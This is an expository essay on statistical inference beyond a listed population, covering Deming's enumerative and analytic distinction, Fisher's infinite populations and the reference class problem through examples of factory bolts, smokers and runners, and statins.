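Many attributes, such as willingness to get the vaccine, have no such official record. The Facebook and Census surveys both asked unvaccinated people whether they were willing to get it, and in late March 2021 the two surveys' state estimates differed by 8.5 points on average and by as much as 16. With so many respondents, random error cannot explain differences that large, so at least one survey was badly wrong, but no one could tell which from the answers alone.

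## Populations that cannot be listed

A surveyor can go back to people who refused to answer, but can't yet survey people who will join the population next year. Many questions are about these future members. The next raven the ornithologist observes may not have hatched yet, and a hospital studies last year's patients to decide how to treat next year's.

Suppose a factory cut 10,000 bolts in March. An inspector draws 1,000 of them by lottery, and 30 are faulty. Each March bolt had a one in ten chance of being drawn, and each April bolt had none. She can't use the Horvitz–Thompson formula for April, because she would have to divide by an inclusion probability of zero. Her chance of drawing any particular 1,000 bolts was the same whether the April bolts are all sound or all faulty, so the draw by itself is no evidence about April. Design-based inference covers only units that had some chance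 of selection, which *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information* lists among the method's main limitations.

### A buyer and a manager

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming built a distinction on this point. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he calls a study *enumerative* if it leads to action on the listed material itself, and *analytic* if it leads to action on the process that produced the material. A buyer deciding what to pay for the March bolts has an enumerative question, while the factory's manager, deciding whether to keep the cutting machine, has an analytic one.

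To tell them apart, Deming asks whether a complete count would settle the matter. If the inspector checks all 10,000 bolts with an accurate gauge and finds 300 faulty, the buyer knows everything she needs to know, but the manager still doesn't know how many of April's bolts will be faulty. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, had already described a complete count of last month's output as "only a bigger sample" of what the same machines might have produced.

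The table gives the 95% margins when 3% of the bolts tested are faulty. The last column assumes that the machine works in April exactly as it did in March, and that one faulty bolt doesn't make the next bolt more likely to be faulty.

| March bolts tested | Margin for March's batch (percentage points) | Margin for April's batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.1 |
| 5,000 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |
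| 10,000 | none | ±0.5 |

The finite-population factor reduces the margin for March to zero, but not the margin for April, because even an unchanged machine won't cut exactly 300 faulty bolts every month. If the factory switches to cheaper steel in April, the last column is useless.

Deming concluded that a statistician can reduce sampling error in an enumerative study as far as she likes, but can't calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic one, since she has no data on future conditions. He quoted a letter in which a large airline promised that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover all the conditions the aircraft would meet later.

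The distinction also affects which cases to study. Suppose researchers compare two wheat treatments on a random sample of the world's farmland. They would get a fair estimate of the average difference, but a farmer needs to know which treatment is better on soil like hers. Deming thought they would do better to deliberately choose a few very different soils and climates, and use chance only to assign treatments to plots. He pointed out that much scientific knowledge has come from places researchers chose for convenience, such as a particular hospital or experimental farm.

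Researchers often leave it unclear which kind of question they are asking. In *What's more general than a whole population?*, Alexander (2015) compares an election in which everybody votes with a registry that records every case of a cancer in a country. A margin of error for the election result would be pointless, because the votes cast decide who wins. A margin for the proportion of women in the registry makes sense only if somebody wants to apply the figure more widely, for instance to future patients. Alexander found 13 medical studies of whole populations that reported confidence intervals or significance tests, but only two discussed any wider group to which the results might apply.

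### Fisher's infinite population

If a margin of error doesn't refer to the listed bolts, it must refer to some other population. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) proposed treating data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population" that a few numbers describe completely. On this view, saying that a die has a one-sixth probability of landing on five means that exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die stayed in its original condition. The inspector's population would be all the bolts the machine would cut if it ran forever as it ran in March. A single number, the proportion $p$ of faulty bolts, describes this population.

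Godambe showed that with a listed population, the likelihood contains no information about the individuals outside the sample. In Fisher's population, by contrast, the probability of finding 300 faulty bolts in 10,000 depends on $p$, and is about 49 times as high if $p$ is 3% as it is if $p$ is 3.5%. The inspector can therefore find the value of $p$ that makes her data most probable, and calculate how much such estimates typically differ from the true value. She can also compare methods, as Fisher did with two common ways to estimate the standard deviation of a bell-shaped population. Both would be exactly right if applied to the whole population, but one needs 14% more observations to be as accurate as the other.

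The obvious objection is that nobody drew a sample from this population. Fisher answered that any set of independent measurements is a random sample of everything that "the same matrix of causal conditions" would produce. He wrote that a practical statistician has to ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" Three years later, in *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population "requires a more precise logical specification". Sterba (2009) reports in *Alternative model-based and design-based frameworks for inference from samples to populations* that Neyman and his colleague Egon Pearson considered such populations fallible and subjective, and that Neyman developed design-based inference as an alternative.

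Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object more harshly that researchers define the population circularly, as whatever their data would be a random sample of. They remark that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". In their example, a researcher counts how many residents of a shelter for victims of domestic abuse want restraining orders. The count is a good basis for planning help for those residents. But she can extend it to all the residents that the same social processes might have produced only if she assumes that women arrive independently and that their chances of admission stay constant. These assumptions may not hold, because family violence is worse at Christmas and staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn away similar women later.

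Such dependence can matter even when it is hard to see. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who judge each case by a similar one among their last four. The officers cite the new offender for a violation half the time if they cited the earlier one, and a tenth of the time if they did not. When 17 of 100 offenders receive citations, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 6.2. The correlation between one case and the next is only about 0.12, which a researcher could easily miss. A bad length of steel that spoils several bolts in a row would likewise make the inspector's calculated margins too narrow.

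Fisher could reply that he required independent measurements and wanted statisticians to test whether the population they had imagined fits the data. His idea is also harmless as a way of describing a process. For example, *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* (2026) treats 14 study guides as the output of a document-writing process and states the assumption that they don't differ systematically from other guides the process produces. But the inspector can't find out whether April's bolts belong to a population just by imagining it. Fisher's statement about the die concerns throws with the die in its original condition, so it remains true if the die wears out, but it may mislead someone betting on next year's throws with the worn die.

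### Counting the future in

The theorem behind the Williams-Stove argument holds for any finite population, including one with members that don't exist yet, so Campbell and Franklin don't need an infinite population. Their critic Indurkhya argued that to generalize about ravens between 8000 BC and AD 12,000, one would need a sample spread evenly over those 20,000 years. Campbell and Franklin ask what could justify this demand. A thousand ravens alive today are one possible subset of all the ravens in that period, and most subsets of that size match the whole. There is no a priori reason to think that birds from a single century are less typical than birds from many. If experience gives us a reason, the argument already requires caution.

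Suppose the factory's cutting tool wears, so that the proportion of faulty bolts rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, from 3% in March to 17.75% in the last month before the factory replaces the tool. The tool cuts 600,000 bolts in those 60 months, and 10.4% of them are faulty. Over 99% of all possible samples of 1,000 of these bolts match that proportion to within three percentage points. But almost no sample the inspector could draw in March would match, because a match needs at least 74 faulty bolts and a random sample of 1,000 March bolts will have about 30.

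If she knows that tools wear, Campbell and Franklin would tell her not to generalize. If she doesn't, they would let her be at least 94% confident of a match, the same figure as for a sample of 1,000 ravens. That figure applies equally to the next month, the next five years or the next century, because the size of the population hardly affects it. But nobody should be as confident about the next century's bolts as about April's. The March data don't justify this difference in confidence either, because a rate that stays at 3% until the end of the month and then jumps to 30% fits them as well as a constant rate does, much as the observed emeralds fit "grue" as well as "green".

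Campbell and Franklin consider change over time, citing the moths of the English Midlands, which reportedly darkened as soot spread in the industrial age. They note that later evidence has cast doubt on the story. They regard such cases as exceptions, mainly among animals and people, and contrast them with the greenness of grass, the whiteness of snow and the law of gravity. This is a good reason to expect gravity to be the same next year, but not a cutting tool, because of what we know about gravity and about tools.

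### Norton's local facts

John Norton, whose example of bismuth came up earlier, holds in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that there are no universal rules of induction. On his *material theory*, facts about a subject justify each inference about it. Hume's charge of circularity applies to any rule such as "if all observed *A*s are *B*, infer that all *A*s are", and using a second rule to justify the first only raises the same question about the second. Norton thinks the problem disappears if science doesn't depend on such rules.

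His main scientific example also concerns things that nobody can list. Physicists are certain that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, including machines that nobody has designed yet. Their certainty comes from the conservation of energy, which rules out every such machine, and not from counting past failures. The German physicist Hermann Helmholtz presented evidence for this law in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63. He went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found each time that when one capacity for work disappears, another replaces it. Helmholtz's survey rested on many experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces.

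Critics object that the problem comes back in a new form. The conservation of energy can justify an inference only if it is true, so physicists need evidence for it. Their inference from that evidence needs another fact to justify it, and so on. It seems that each fact must be more general than the last, with no natural place to stop, and that the first scientists could never have started.

Norton replies that facts support one another in a network rather than a ladder. The evidence for the conservation of energy comes from calorimetry, electrochemistry and mechanics, and many of these results support one another. After Einstein identified mass with energy, for instance, chemists' evidence that mass is conserved also became evidence for the conservation of energy. Scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, provided that they later find independent support for it. Norton accepts that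 the network contains circles, but he thinks a critic has to show that a particular circle does harm, either by producing a contradiction or by leaving the answer open. Rules that justify themselves do leave it open, as in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a crystal gazer who relies on his crystal ball to establish that crystal gazing works.

Norton's answer works against the claim that each fact needs a more general one behind it, but it is weaker against Hume. Every experiment in the network took place in the past, so someone who doubts that past results will hold tomorrow doubts all of them at once and can't settle her doubt about one by appealing to another. The philosopher Elliott Sober also held that background theories connect observations to hypotheses, yet he concluded that Hume's sceptical thesis survives. Norton thinks that once scientists have justified each inference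 by the facts of its own field, nothing called "induction" remains to be justified.

The manager can use Norton's theory without settling that dispute. To apply it, she has to ask how quickly tool steel wears and whether the supplier has changed its alloy. If nobody knows, she isn't yet entitled, by Norton's standard, to project March's 3% onto next year, however many bolts the inspector has tested.

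### Samples repeated over time

The inspector could also test bolts every month. With a quarter-point rise each month, she would learn little from March and April alone, even if she counted every bolt, because chance typically produces a difference of that size between two months. After four complete monthly counts, the upward trend would be about three times its standard deviation, which would be good evidence that the tool was wearing.

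If she finds no trend, she has a better basis for prediction than a single month could give her. Deming says a process is in *statistical control* when its results vary like the numbers on chips drawn from a well-stirred bowl, with each chip put back before the next draw. He used a test from the engineer Walter Shewhart that requires at least 100 readings. If a process passes, its results can be used to predict the next hundred or thousand, and a later reading outside the expected limits is a reason to look for a cause.

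But the months she has tested are themselves a sample, and all of them are in the past. Suppose the process has been steady for 24 months, and each month carries the same unknown chance of a sudden change, such as a bad delivery of steel. By the usual 95% standard, 24 steady months are consistent with a chance as high as 11.7% a month. At that rate, the probability of at least one change in the next year is 78%. Even this calculation assumes that the monthly chance will be the same next year as in the past two.

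She can sometimes allow for changes she expects. If the factory plans to use its older machine more, she can reweight her results by machine, as in post-stratification. This works only if each machine's fault rate stays the same, and she has to rely on people who know the machines to judge that. Deming worked with a railway that carried pellets of iron ore, where two years of tests showed only a weak relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The railway could use this result because its engineers and accountants were confident that the relation would be about the same in the following years, though Deming wrote that statistical theory could not have predicted this.

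He had found the same reliance on experience at the US National Bureau of Standards, which tested electrical resistors and certified their accuracy. For one typical resistor, the certificate allowed an error 50 times as large as the variation between the bureau's repeated measurements. The staff had not tested how that resistor would change with time or after its journey back to the owner, so they based the wider limit on many years' experience with similar resistors.

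## Why the probability changes with the reference class

The Bureau of Standards had to decide which resistors were similar enough to the one it was certifying. Anyone who applies a frequency to an individual makes a similar choice, and a different choice often gives a different probability.

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged 30 survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith's probability of surviving the year therefore depends on which class is used. All three rates can be correct, because they describe different groups of people.

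Generalizations without exceptions can't all be true if they make conflicting predictions about Smith. If everybody aged 30 survived the year and everybody with cancer died, Smith would be a counterexample to one of those claims. But all three of Venn's rates can be true whether Smith survives or dies.

Reichenbach wrote that an individual "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Devanesan, 2023, *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*). He called this the problem of the reference class.

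Venn thought the problem was mild when one class lies inside another, as Englishmen lie inside mankind, because we can then use the narrower class if it has enough members. He worried more about classes that only partly overlap. Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Most people would send him to Madeira, because the state of his lungs probably matters more than his birthplace. Venn agreed, but he pointed out that this judgment comes from medical knowledge, not from the two rates.

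### Ten smokers who run

Even complete and accurate data on two groups may not be enough to determine the rate of illness among people who belong to both. Suppose a doctor examines 100 smokers and 100 runners, the full membership of each group, and finds that 30 of the smokers and 5 of the runners are ill. Ten people belong to both groups. The rate of illness among those ten could be anything from 0% to 50%. It is 0% if none of the ill smokers run, and 50% if all five ill runners also smoke.

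Picking a person at random doesn't solve this either. If the doctor draws one of the 100 smokers by lottery, she has a 30% chance of picking somebody ill. But if she then learns that the woman she picked is one of the ten runners, 30% may be far too high or too low.

Reichenbach advised people to make no judgement when neither class is inside the other. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, thinks a judgement is sometimes reasonable. In his example, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for at least twelve years, and a neighbour's dachshund, Flint, belongs to both classes. If this is all anyone knows, Thorn considers it reasonable to conclude that Flint's probability of reaching twelve is between 40% and 60%.

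The rates in two classes don't support the guess that the rate in their overlap lies between them. The guess is natural, and Venn also expected it to hold in most practical cases, but it is often wrong. If smoking and diabetes each make heart attacks more likely, diabetics who smoke will probably have a higher rate of heart attacks than either smokers or diabetics in general. An intermediate rate is more plausible for the ten smokers who run, because smoking is bad for people and running is usually good for them. The doctor needs to know these effects before she can choose a sensible figure.

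She could also examine the ten. If four of them are ill, she would have a rate of 40% for people who smoke and run, higher than the rate in either of the original groups. But some of the ten are older than others and some smoke more, so she could divide them again.

### Did Alfred pay?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a legal version of the problem in 1977. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2018) describes an event at which 500 people are in the stands but only 25 have paid. Nobody issued tickets, so there is no other evidence about whether a spectator called Alfred paid. The probability that he didn't pay is apparently 95%. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet it seems wrong to hold Alfred liable on this evidence.

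Bolinger's main explanation is that a high probability can justify a high degree of belief without justifying anyone in treating the question as closed. If a mistake would seriously wrong Alfred, the court should not ignore the remaining 5%. In an appendix, she also asks whether the frequency justifies the high degree of belief in the first place. She changes the numbers and adds two facts about Alfred, that he is Canadian and a former Boy Scout:

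| Class | People | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stands | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Former scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell this version in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* and add that Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. They conclude that there are no data for the narrowest class he belongs to, and no clear basis for choosing between the scouts' rate and the Canadians'.

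If Alfred is the only Canadian scout, these counts prove that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian.

Bolinger doesn't say that Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the counts don't settle whether he paid. They do show that at least one Canadian scout paid and at most one did not, because only one scout and only one Canadian failed to pay. Since there are only three Canadians, the share of Canadian scouts who did not pay must be zero, one third or one half, far below the 99% for the whole crowd.

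If there were an eleventh payer, the nine scouts and two Canadians could all be different people and the puzzle would return, so the slip doesn't affect the general point. But it is a good reason to keep the counts, because no one could have worked out from the three percentages alone that Alfred paid.

### The narrowest class

Most theories of direct inference include the rule Reichenbach recommended, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Bolinger, like Roth and Tolbert, discusses a real case in which somebody should have followed it. The historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the black men at the club were attendants. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not, so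 he belonged to a narrower class, black men out of uniform, that contained no attendants.

Roth and Tolbert conclude that clothing would have been a better basis for the woman's guess than race. Bolinger thinks she would have been wrong to rely on race even if it had made her guess very probable. Many people make the same assumption about black men, who are therefore harmed by such mistakes again and again.

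The rule seems so obvious that its supporters have rarely argued for it, according to Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. He supplies an argument based on accuracy. Suppose the doctor gives each of the ten smoking runners a probability of being ill. Her penalty for each person is the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the person is ill and 0 if not. If she can't tell the ten apart, she has to give them all the same probability, $r$. When a share $p$ of them are ill, her average penalty is

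$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her choice, and the second is smallest when $r$ equals $p$. Since four of the ten are ill, her total penalty is 2.40 if she uses their own rate of 40%. It would be 2.50 with the smokers' rate of 30% and 3.63 with the runners' rate of 5%.

Thorn proves that this result holds for every *proper* scoring rule, not only the one that squares the differences. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting a probability other than her own. Improper rules are poor measures of accuracy because people can expect better scores under them by misreporting what they believe.

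The theorem applies to the total score for a class, so the scores for some members may be worse. If the doctor had used 30% for everyone, she would have scored better on the six healthy people and worse on the four ill ones. She can't exploit this without knowing who is healthy, so the argument still gives her a reason to use 40%. But it requires her to know the exact rate in the narrower class. Thorn acknowledges this limit, which matters when a narrow class is so small that its rate is uncertain.

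Taken literally, the rule also leads to the class whose only member is John Smith, since that is the narrowest class that contains him. The death rate in that class will be either 0% or 100%, so the rule seems to give Smith a probability of 0 or 1 without indicating which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg suggested that a narrower class should override a broader one only if what we know about the narrower class conflicts with the broader rate. Beforehand, we know only that the rate in Smith's class of one is between 0% and 100%. This doesn't conflict with the 80% rate for people with cancer, so the 80% rate still applies.

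Kyburg was also the first to notice, in 1961, that people can construct classes to get whatever answer they want. Suppose there are 1,000 dachshunds besides Flint, and 700 of them live to twelve. If we put Flint in a class with the 300 that die younger, at most one of those 301 dogs reaches twelve, so the rate is below 0.4%. If we put him in a class with the other 700, the rate is over 99.8%. Both classes contain Flint, and both are narrower than the class of all dachshunds.

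These rates are true, but they are no evidence about how long Flint will live, because whoever made the classes sorted the other dogs by how long they lived and then added Flint by name. Thorn's theorem doesn't support using the rates, because it applies only to descriptions that a forecaster can use to sort individuals, and a forecaster can't sort living dogs by their age at death.

A general rule that excludes such classes is harder to state. Kyburg and others required classes to be "projectable", philosophers' term for attributes that support predictions, as green does and grue does not. But as Thorn complains, they left the term unexplained. Bolinger mentions that people can also defend a choice of class by arguing that it is a natural grouping or that its defining attribute is causally connected to the outcome. A doctor reading a biopsy, for example, considers the size and shape of a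 growth but ignores the day of the week it was found. Biology gives the doctor good reasons for this, but it doesn't supply a general rule for choosing classes.

### Classes that nobody can usefully divide

Salmon, the philosopher who gave the crystal gazer example, looked for a rule for when to stop dividing a class. He called a class *homogeneous* if no further division of it changes the rate of the attribute. If smoking runners born on a Tuesday are ill exactly as often as other smoking runners, the day of birth is irrelevant. Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the individual. The doctor would then use a narrower class than all smokers, because their rate changes when she separates out the runners, but she would not have to narrow it to a class of one.

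A finite group can meet this condition exactly only if all or none of its members have the attribute. If four people in a group of ten are ill, and we split the group into three and seven, neither part can have a rate of exactly 40%. Salmon avoided this difficulty by defining his classes as infinite sequences of events, but that makes his definition hard to apply to a list of patients.

Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify homogeneity from finite data, because the condition covers every possible division. A hospital that records 20 yes-or-no facts about each of 1,000 patients has over a million possible descriptions, about a thousand for every patient. Even a single division can be hard to judge. If every patient has the same 30% chance of relapse and the hospital splits them into two equal groups by an irrelevant attribute, chance alone will typically produce a difference of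 about three percentage points between the groups. A real difference of two points could therefore easily go unnoticed, and by the usual 95% standard, about one irrelevant attribute in twenty would seem to be related to relapse.

Homogeneity may also be the wrong requirement. Suppose a person's physical condition and surroundings completely determine whether he will die within a year. Then the only homogeneous classes are those in which everyone dies and those in which no one does. Smith's probability of dying would be 0 or 1, which doesn't help a doctor who can't tell which class Smith is in.

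Roth and Tolbert think the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. She can use a machine-learning technique called multicalibration to keep her predictions consistent with the rates in many classes. Roth and Tolbert agree, though, that this doesn't settle the probability for any one person.

### Everybody's problem

Hájek, whose arguments against finite frequentism came up at the start, argued in 2007 that the main alternative accounts of probability have versions of the reference class problem too. If he is right, the problem is not a good reason to give up on frequencies for one of those accounts.

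On the classical account, associated with Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The probability depends on which cases are chosen, as it did in the choice between colourings and numbers of black ravens. On Carnap's logical account, a hypothesis has a probability only in relation to a statement of evidence. "Smith is 30" and "Smith has cancer" can give the same hypothesis different probabilities, so choosing the evidence is much like choosing a reference class. Carnap told people to use all their evidence. But a full description of Smith probably fits nobody else, so the probability depends heavily on which of Carnap's many rules for assigning probabilities they use.

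A *propensity* is a physical tendency of an arrangement to produce a result, such as a coin-tossing machine's tendency to produce heads. If a propensity belongs to repeatable conditions, someone has to specify those conditions. A machine that tosses coins with varying force may produce heads half the time, while the same machine set to one exact force may nearly always produce heads. Any toss is an instance of both arrangements.

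Subjectivists hold that probabilities are people's degrees of belief. If they also require those beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to decide which frequencies. De Finetti avoided the question because he required only that a person's beliefs be coherent. But Devanesan points out that coherence allows a person to believe to degree 0.99 that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided she believes to degree 0.01 that it won't. Hájek calls accounts that avoid choosing a reference class in this way "no-theory" theories. They leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide her decisions.

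A Bayesian doesn't have to choose between smokers and runners as the reference class, because she can calculate one probability from her prior and everything she knows about a person. But for the ten smokers who run, before anyone has examined them, that probability depends on what her prior implies about the overlap. If she considers every possible number of ill people among the ten, from 0 to 5, equally likely, each of the ten has a 25% probability of being ill. If she instead gives equal probability to every way of distributing illness among the 190 people that fits the two counts, the figure is about 2.6%. She therefore has to choose a prior instead of choosing between 5% and 30%, and the second prior gives a probability below both rates.

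### Probability given what?

Hájek's own proposal is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ as

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}$$

Hájek thinks it makes no more sense to ask for *the* probability that Smith will die this year than to ask how far away London is without saying from where. The probability is 2% given that he is a man of 30 and 80% given that he has cancer. These figures don't conflict, because they are answers to different questions.

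This resembles Campbell and Franklin's view that probability is always relative to premises. It means nobody needs to search for a fact about Smith that makes one of the three rates his real probability. But Smith's doctor still has to decide what to do, and she can't act on both 2% and 80%. Hájek calls this problem *epistemological* and concedes that it remains. He claims to have dissolved only the *metaphysical* problem of what Smith's probability is.

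Venn similarly thought that probabilities describe long series of people and that nothing follows about Smith as an individual. He used the example of an insurance company to show how someone can still act on such probabilities, and where this method fails.

The smokers and runners can illustrate his argument. Suppose a company pays £1,000 to any policyholder who falls ill, and that the rates of illness in the two groups stay the same every year. The company charges smokers £300 and runners £50. If all the smokers and all the runners buy the policies for their groups, including ten people who buy both, the company collects exactly what it pays out, and it doesn't need to know the rate of illness among the ten who buy both.

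The ten will soon notice that the runners' policy offers the same cover for a sixth of the price. If they all drop the smokers' policy, the company collects £27,000 from the remaining 90 smokers. It pays those 90 £30,000 if none of the ten ever falls ill and £25,000 if five of the ten do each year, so it could lose £3,000 or gain £2,000. Its profit now depends on the rate of illness among the ten, which neither of its tables contains. Venn concluded that the company's only sensible course would be to calculate separately for people in both groups.

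### One patient and a statin

A patient deciding whether to take a drug is in a worse position than the company, because she can't average her result over a hundred lives. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, discusses a chart that the Mayo Clinic gives people considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Of 100 people like those in the trials, 3 will have a heart attack within ten years if untreated and 2 if they take the drug. Doctors usually tell a patient that her own risk is 3% and the statin would lower it to 2%.

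Fuller thinks this treats the 3% as a propensity inside the patient, like the tendency of a 100-sided die with three grey faces to land on grey, which one could discover by examining the die. The trials are more like an urn with 3 grey balls among 100. The 3% chance of drawing a grey ball comes from the contents of the urn, not from anything about the ball drawn. Heart attacks may not be chance events at all, and even if they are, the average probability for a population can be far from the probability for most of its members. Fuller notes that the rate of heart attacks and strokes ranges from under 1% to over 50% in common groups of patients.

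He therefore proposes to interpret the 3% as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a doctor should expect this patient to have a heart attack if the trials are her only evidence. This avoids any claim about propensities and makes clear that the number describes the doctor's uncertainty.

Devanesan replies that even under this interpretation, a doctor who wants a rational degree of belief still has to know which rates should determine it. The patient may also smoke, have diabetes or be an athlete, and the rate is different in each of those classes. Devanesan also describes a patient who takes two drugs. Doctors may know the effect of each drug alone, but together the effects might add up, cancel out or do harm.

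Fuller's partial answer is that a doctor with further evidence can start from the 3% and update it. To do this for a smoker, she needs to know how much more common smoking is among people who have heart attacks than among those who don't. For a smoker with diabetes, she needs to know how common the combination is in each group, and separate figures for smoking and diabetes don't determine that. So Devanesan is right that Fuller's interpretation doesn't solve the reference class problem, although it describes more clearly what the 3% means.

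Devanesan goes further and claims that if nobody knows how two causes interact, there is no rational degree of belief to adopt. That may be true if a rational belief has to be a single number, but the patient can sometimes make a sensible decision without one. Suppose her doctor is confident that her risk is between 3% and 12%, and that a statin cuts it by a third, as it did on average in the trials. The drug would reduce her risk by one to four percentage points. If she would take it for any reduction of more than half a point, she should take it whichever figure is right. If she wants a reduction of at least two points, she should take it only if her risk is 6% or more, so the choice of class matters again. The reduction of a third also comes from one class of people, the trial participants, and may not apply to her.

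For cases like these, Devanesan recommends working out the probability from a causal model of how smoking, diabetes and the drug affect the heart, instead of trying to combine rates from different classes. Venn relied on the same kind of causal knowledge when he judged that Smith's lungs mattered more than his birthplace. A model can predict a rate for diabetic smokers who take statins even if no table lists one. To check that prediction, researchers have to find such patients, who may be rare, and count their heart attacks.

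## Choosing a class when data are limited

A doctor who looks for diabetic smokers on statins may find only a handful, and a rate from so few people is a poor guide to the rate among others like them. Venn said that we reject very narrow classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason", because they have too few members to give a stable average. In *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, Wallmann (2017) examines what to do when the rate is known precisely for a broad class but only vaguely for a narrower, more relevant one.

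Suppose that a hospital performed 10,000 operations last year, and that 1,200 of the patients, or 12%, came back within a month with complications. The hospital counts these returns but doesn't record which patients they were. About 1,000 of the 10,000 had kidney disease. A doctor picks 20 of those by lottery, telephones them, and learns that 5 came back. That is 25%, with a standard error (the standard deviation of such an estimate) of

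$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{20}}=0.097$$

or nearly ten percentage points. An exact method gives a 95% range of 9% to 49%. The doctor wants the probability that one of the other 980 kidney patients came back. The 12% is exact, but it describes surgical patients in general. The 25% describes the right kind of patient, but it could easily be ten points out. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help her much, because he didn't say how reliable the statistics have to be.

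### When a vague rate gives way to a precise one

Kyburg proposed rules for choosing a class when data are limited. In the version he published with Choh Man Teng in 2001, which Wallmann sets out, each class has a range of possible rates. If neither of two ranges lies wholly inside the other, they conflict, and we use the range for the more specific class. If one lies inside the other, we use the narrower range, whichever class it belongs to. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a degree, but all we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% of them do. Because 25% lies within that range, Kyburg's rules let us use the statewide rate for a southern Californian.

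In the hospital example, 12% lies inside the range from 9% to 49%, so the doctor should answer 12%, and her telephone calls don't change that. Kyburg had a good reason for letting precise rates override vague ones. Otherwise the class containing only John Smith, whose rate we know only to be either 0% or 100%, would override every broader class.

But under these rules, one more returning patient can change the answer abruptly. If six of the 20 patients had come back, the range would be 11.9% to 54%, which just includes 12%, so the answer would still be exactly 12%. With seven, the range would be 15% to 59%, which excludes 12%, and the answer would become "between 15% and 59%". The choice of confidence level can have the same effect. At 80% confidence, the doctor's original five returns give a range of 13% to 41%, which also excludes 12%, so under the rules she would use that range instead.

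Thorn adapts another objection from an example published in 1987. Of all the balls in urns made by the ACME company, 51% are red. One of these urns holds 100 balls, and a lamp that reveals only which balls are white shows us 49 of them. At most 51 of the 100 can then be red, and only if every ball that isn't white is red. Kyburg's rules still give a ball from this urn a 51% probability of being red, because 51% lies within the range from 0% to 51%. This can't be right, because the urn's share of red balls can't be above the average and may be well below it.

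### Thorn's expected frequencies

Thorn concludes that even slight information about a narrow class should stop us from simply using the broad rate. His test is whether we know anything about the narrow class's rate that we wouldn't know about the rate in an arbitrary group of the same size from the broad class. We wouldn't know that an arbitrary 100 ACME balls included 49 white ones, so the information from the lamp stops us from simply using the 51%. The rate in *any* class of one is either 0% or 100%, so knowing this about a patient's own class of one doesn't stop us from applying the broad rate to him.

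The doctor's calls are special information, so she needs a replacement for the 12%. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn recommends the *expected frequency* of the narrow class, which is the average of its possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. He finds these probabilities by counting groups, as Williams did.

Over 60% of the possible samples of 20 kidney patients have a return rate within ten points of the rate for all 1,000, whatever that rate is. Thorn would therefore give a probability of at least 0.6 that the overall rate is between 15% and 35%. The kidney patients are also one of the possible groups of 1,000 from the hospital's 10,000 patients. Nearly all such groups have rates close to 12%, and of the few with rates between 15% and 35%, most are close to 15%. So if the kidney patients' rate is in that range, Thorn would expect it to be about 15%. He repeats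 this for wider and narrower ranges and averages the results. The counting argument gives only minimum probabilities, so his answer is a range, roughly 17% to 23% for the hospital.

A large sample from the narrow class almost completely overrides the broad rate. In Thorn's example, about 20% of Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, but 40% of a sample of 1,000 voters from Nuremberg did. His method puts the expected frequency for Nuremberg between 38.6% and 39.9%. With a sample of 100, it would be between 35.7% and 39.4%.

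This method improves on ignoring the sample, but it treats the kidney patients as an arbitrary group when it picks a rate within each range. If the doctor thought they were an arbitrary group, she would learn almost nothing from her calls. Of the 9,980 patients she hasn't called, 1,195 came back, so she would expect a rate of just under 12% among the remaining kidney patients. Thorn avoids this result by holding that if the rate in a sample differs from the rate in the broad class, we should conclude that the narrow class is unusual rather than that the sample is misleading. That is sensible if classes like this one often have unusual rates. But if they do, it is hard to see why the rate should be close to 15% when the range runs from 15% to 35%.

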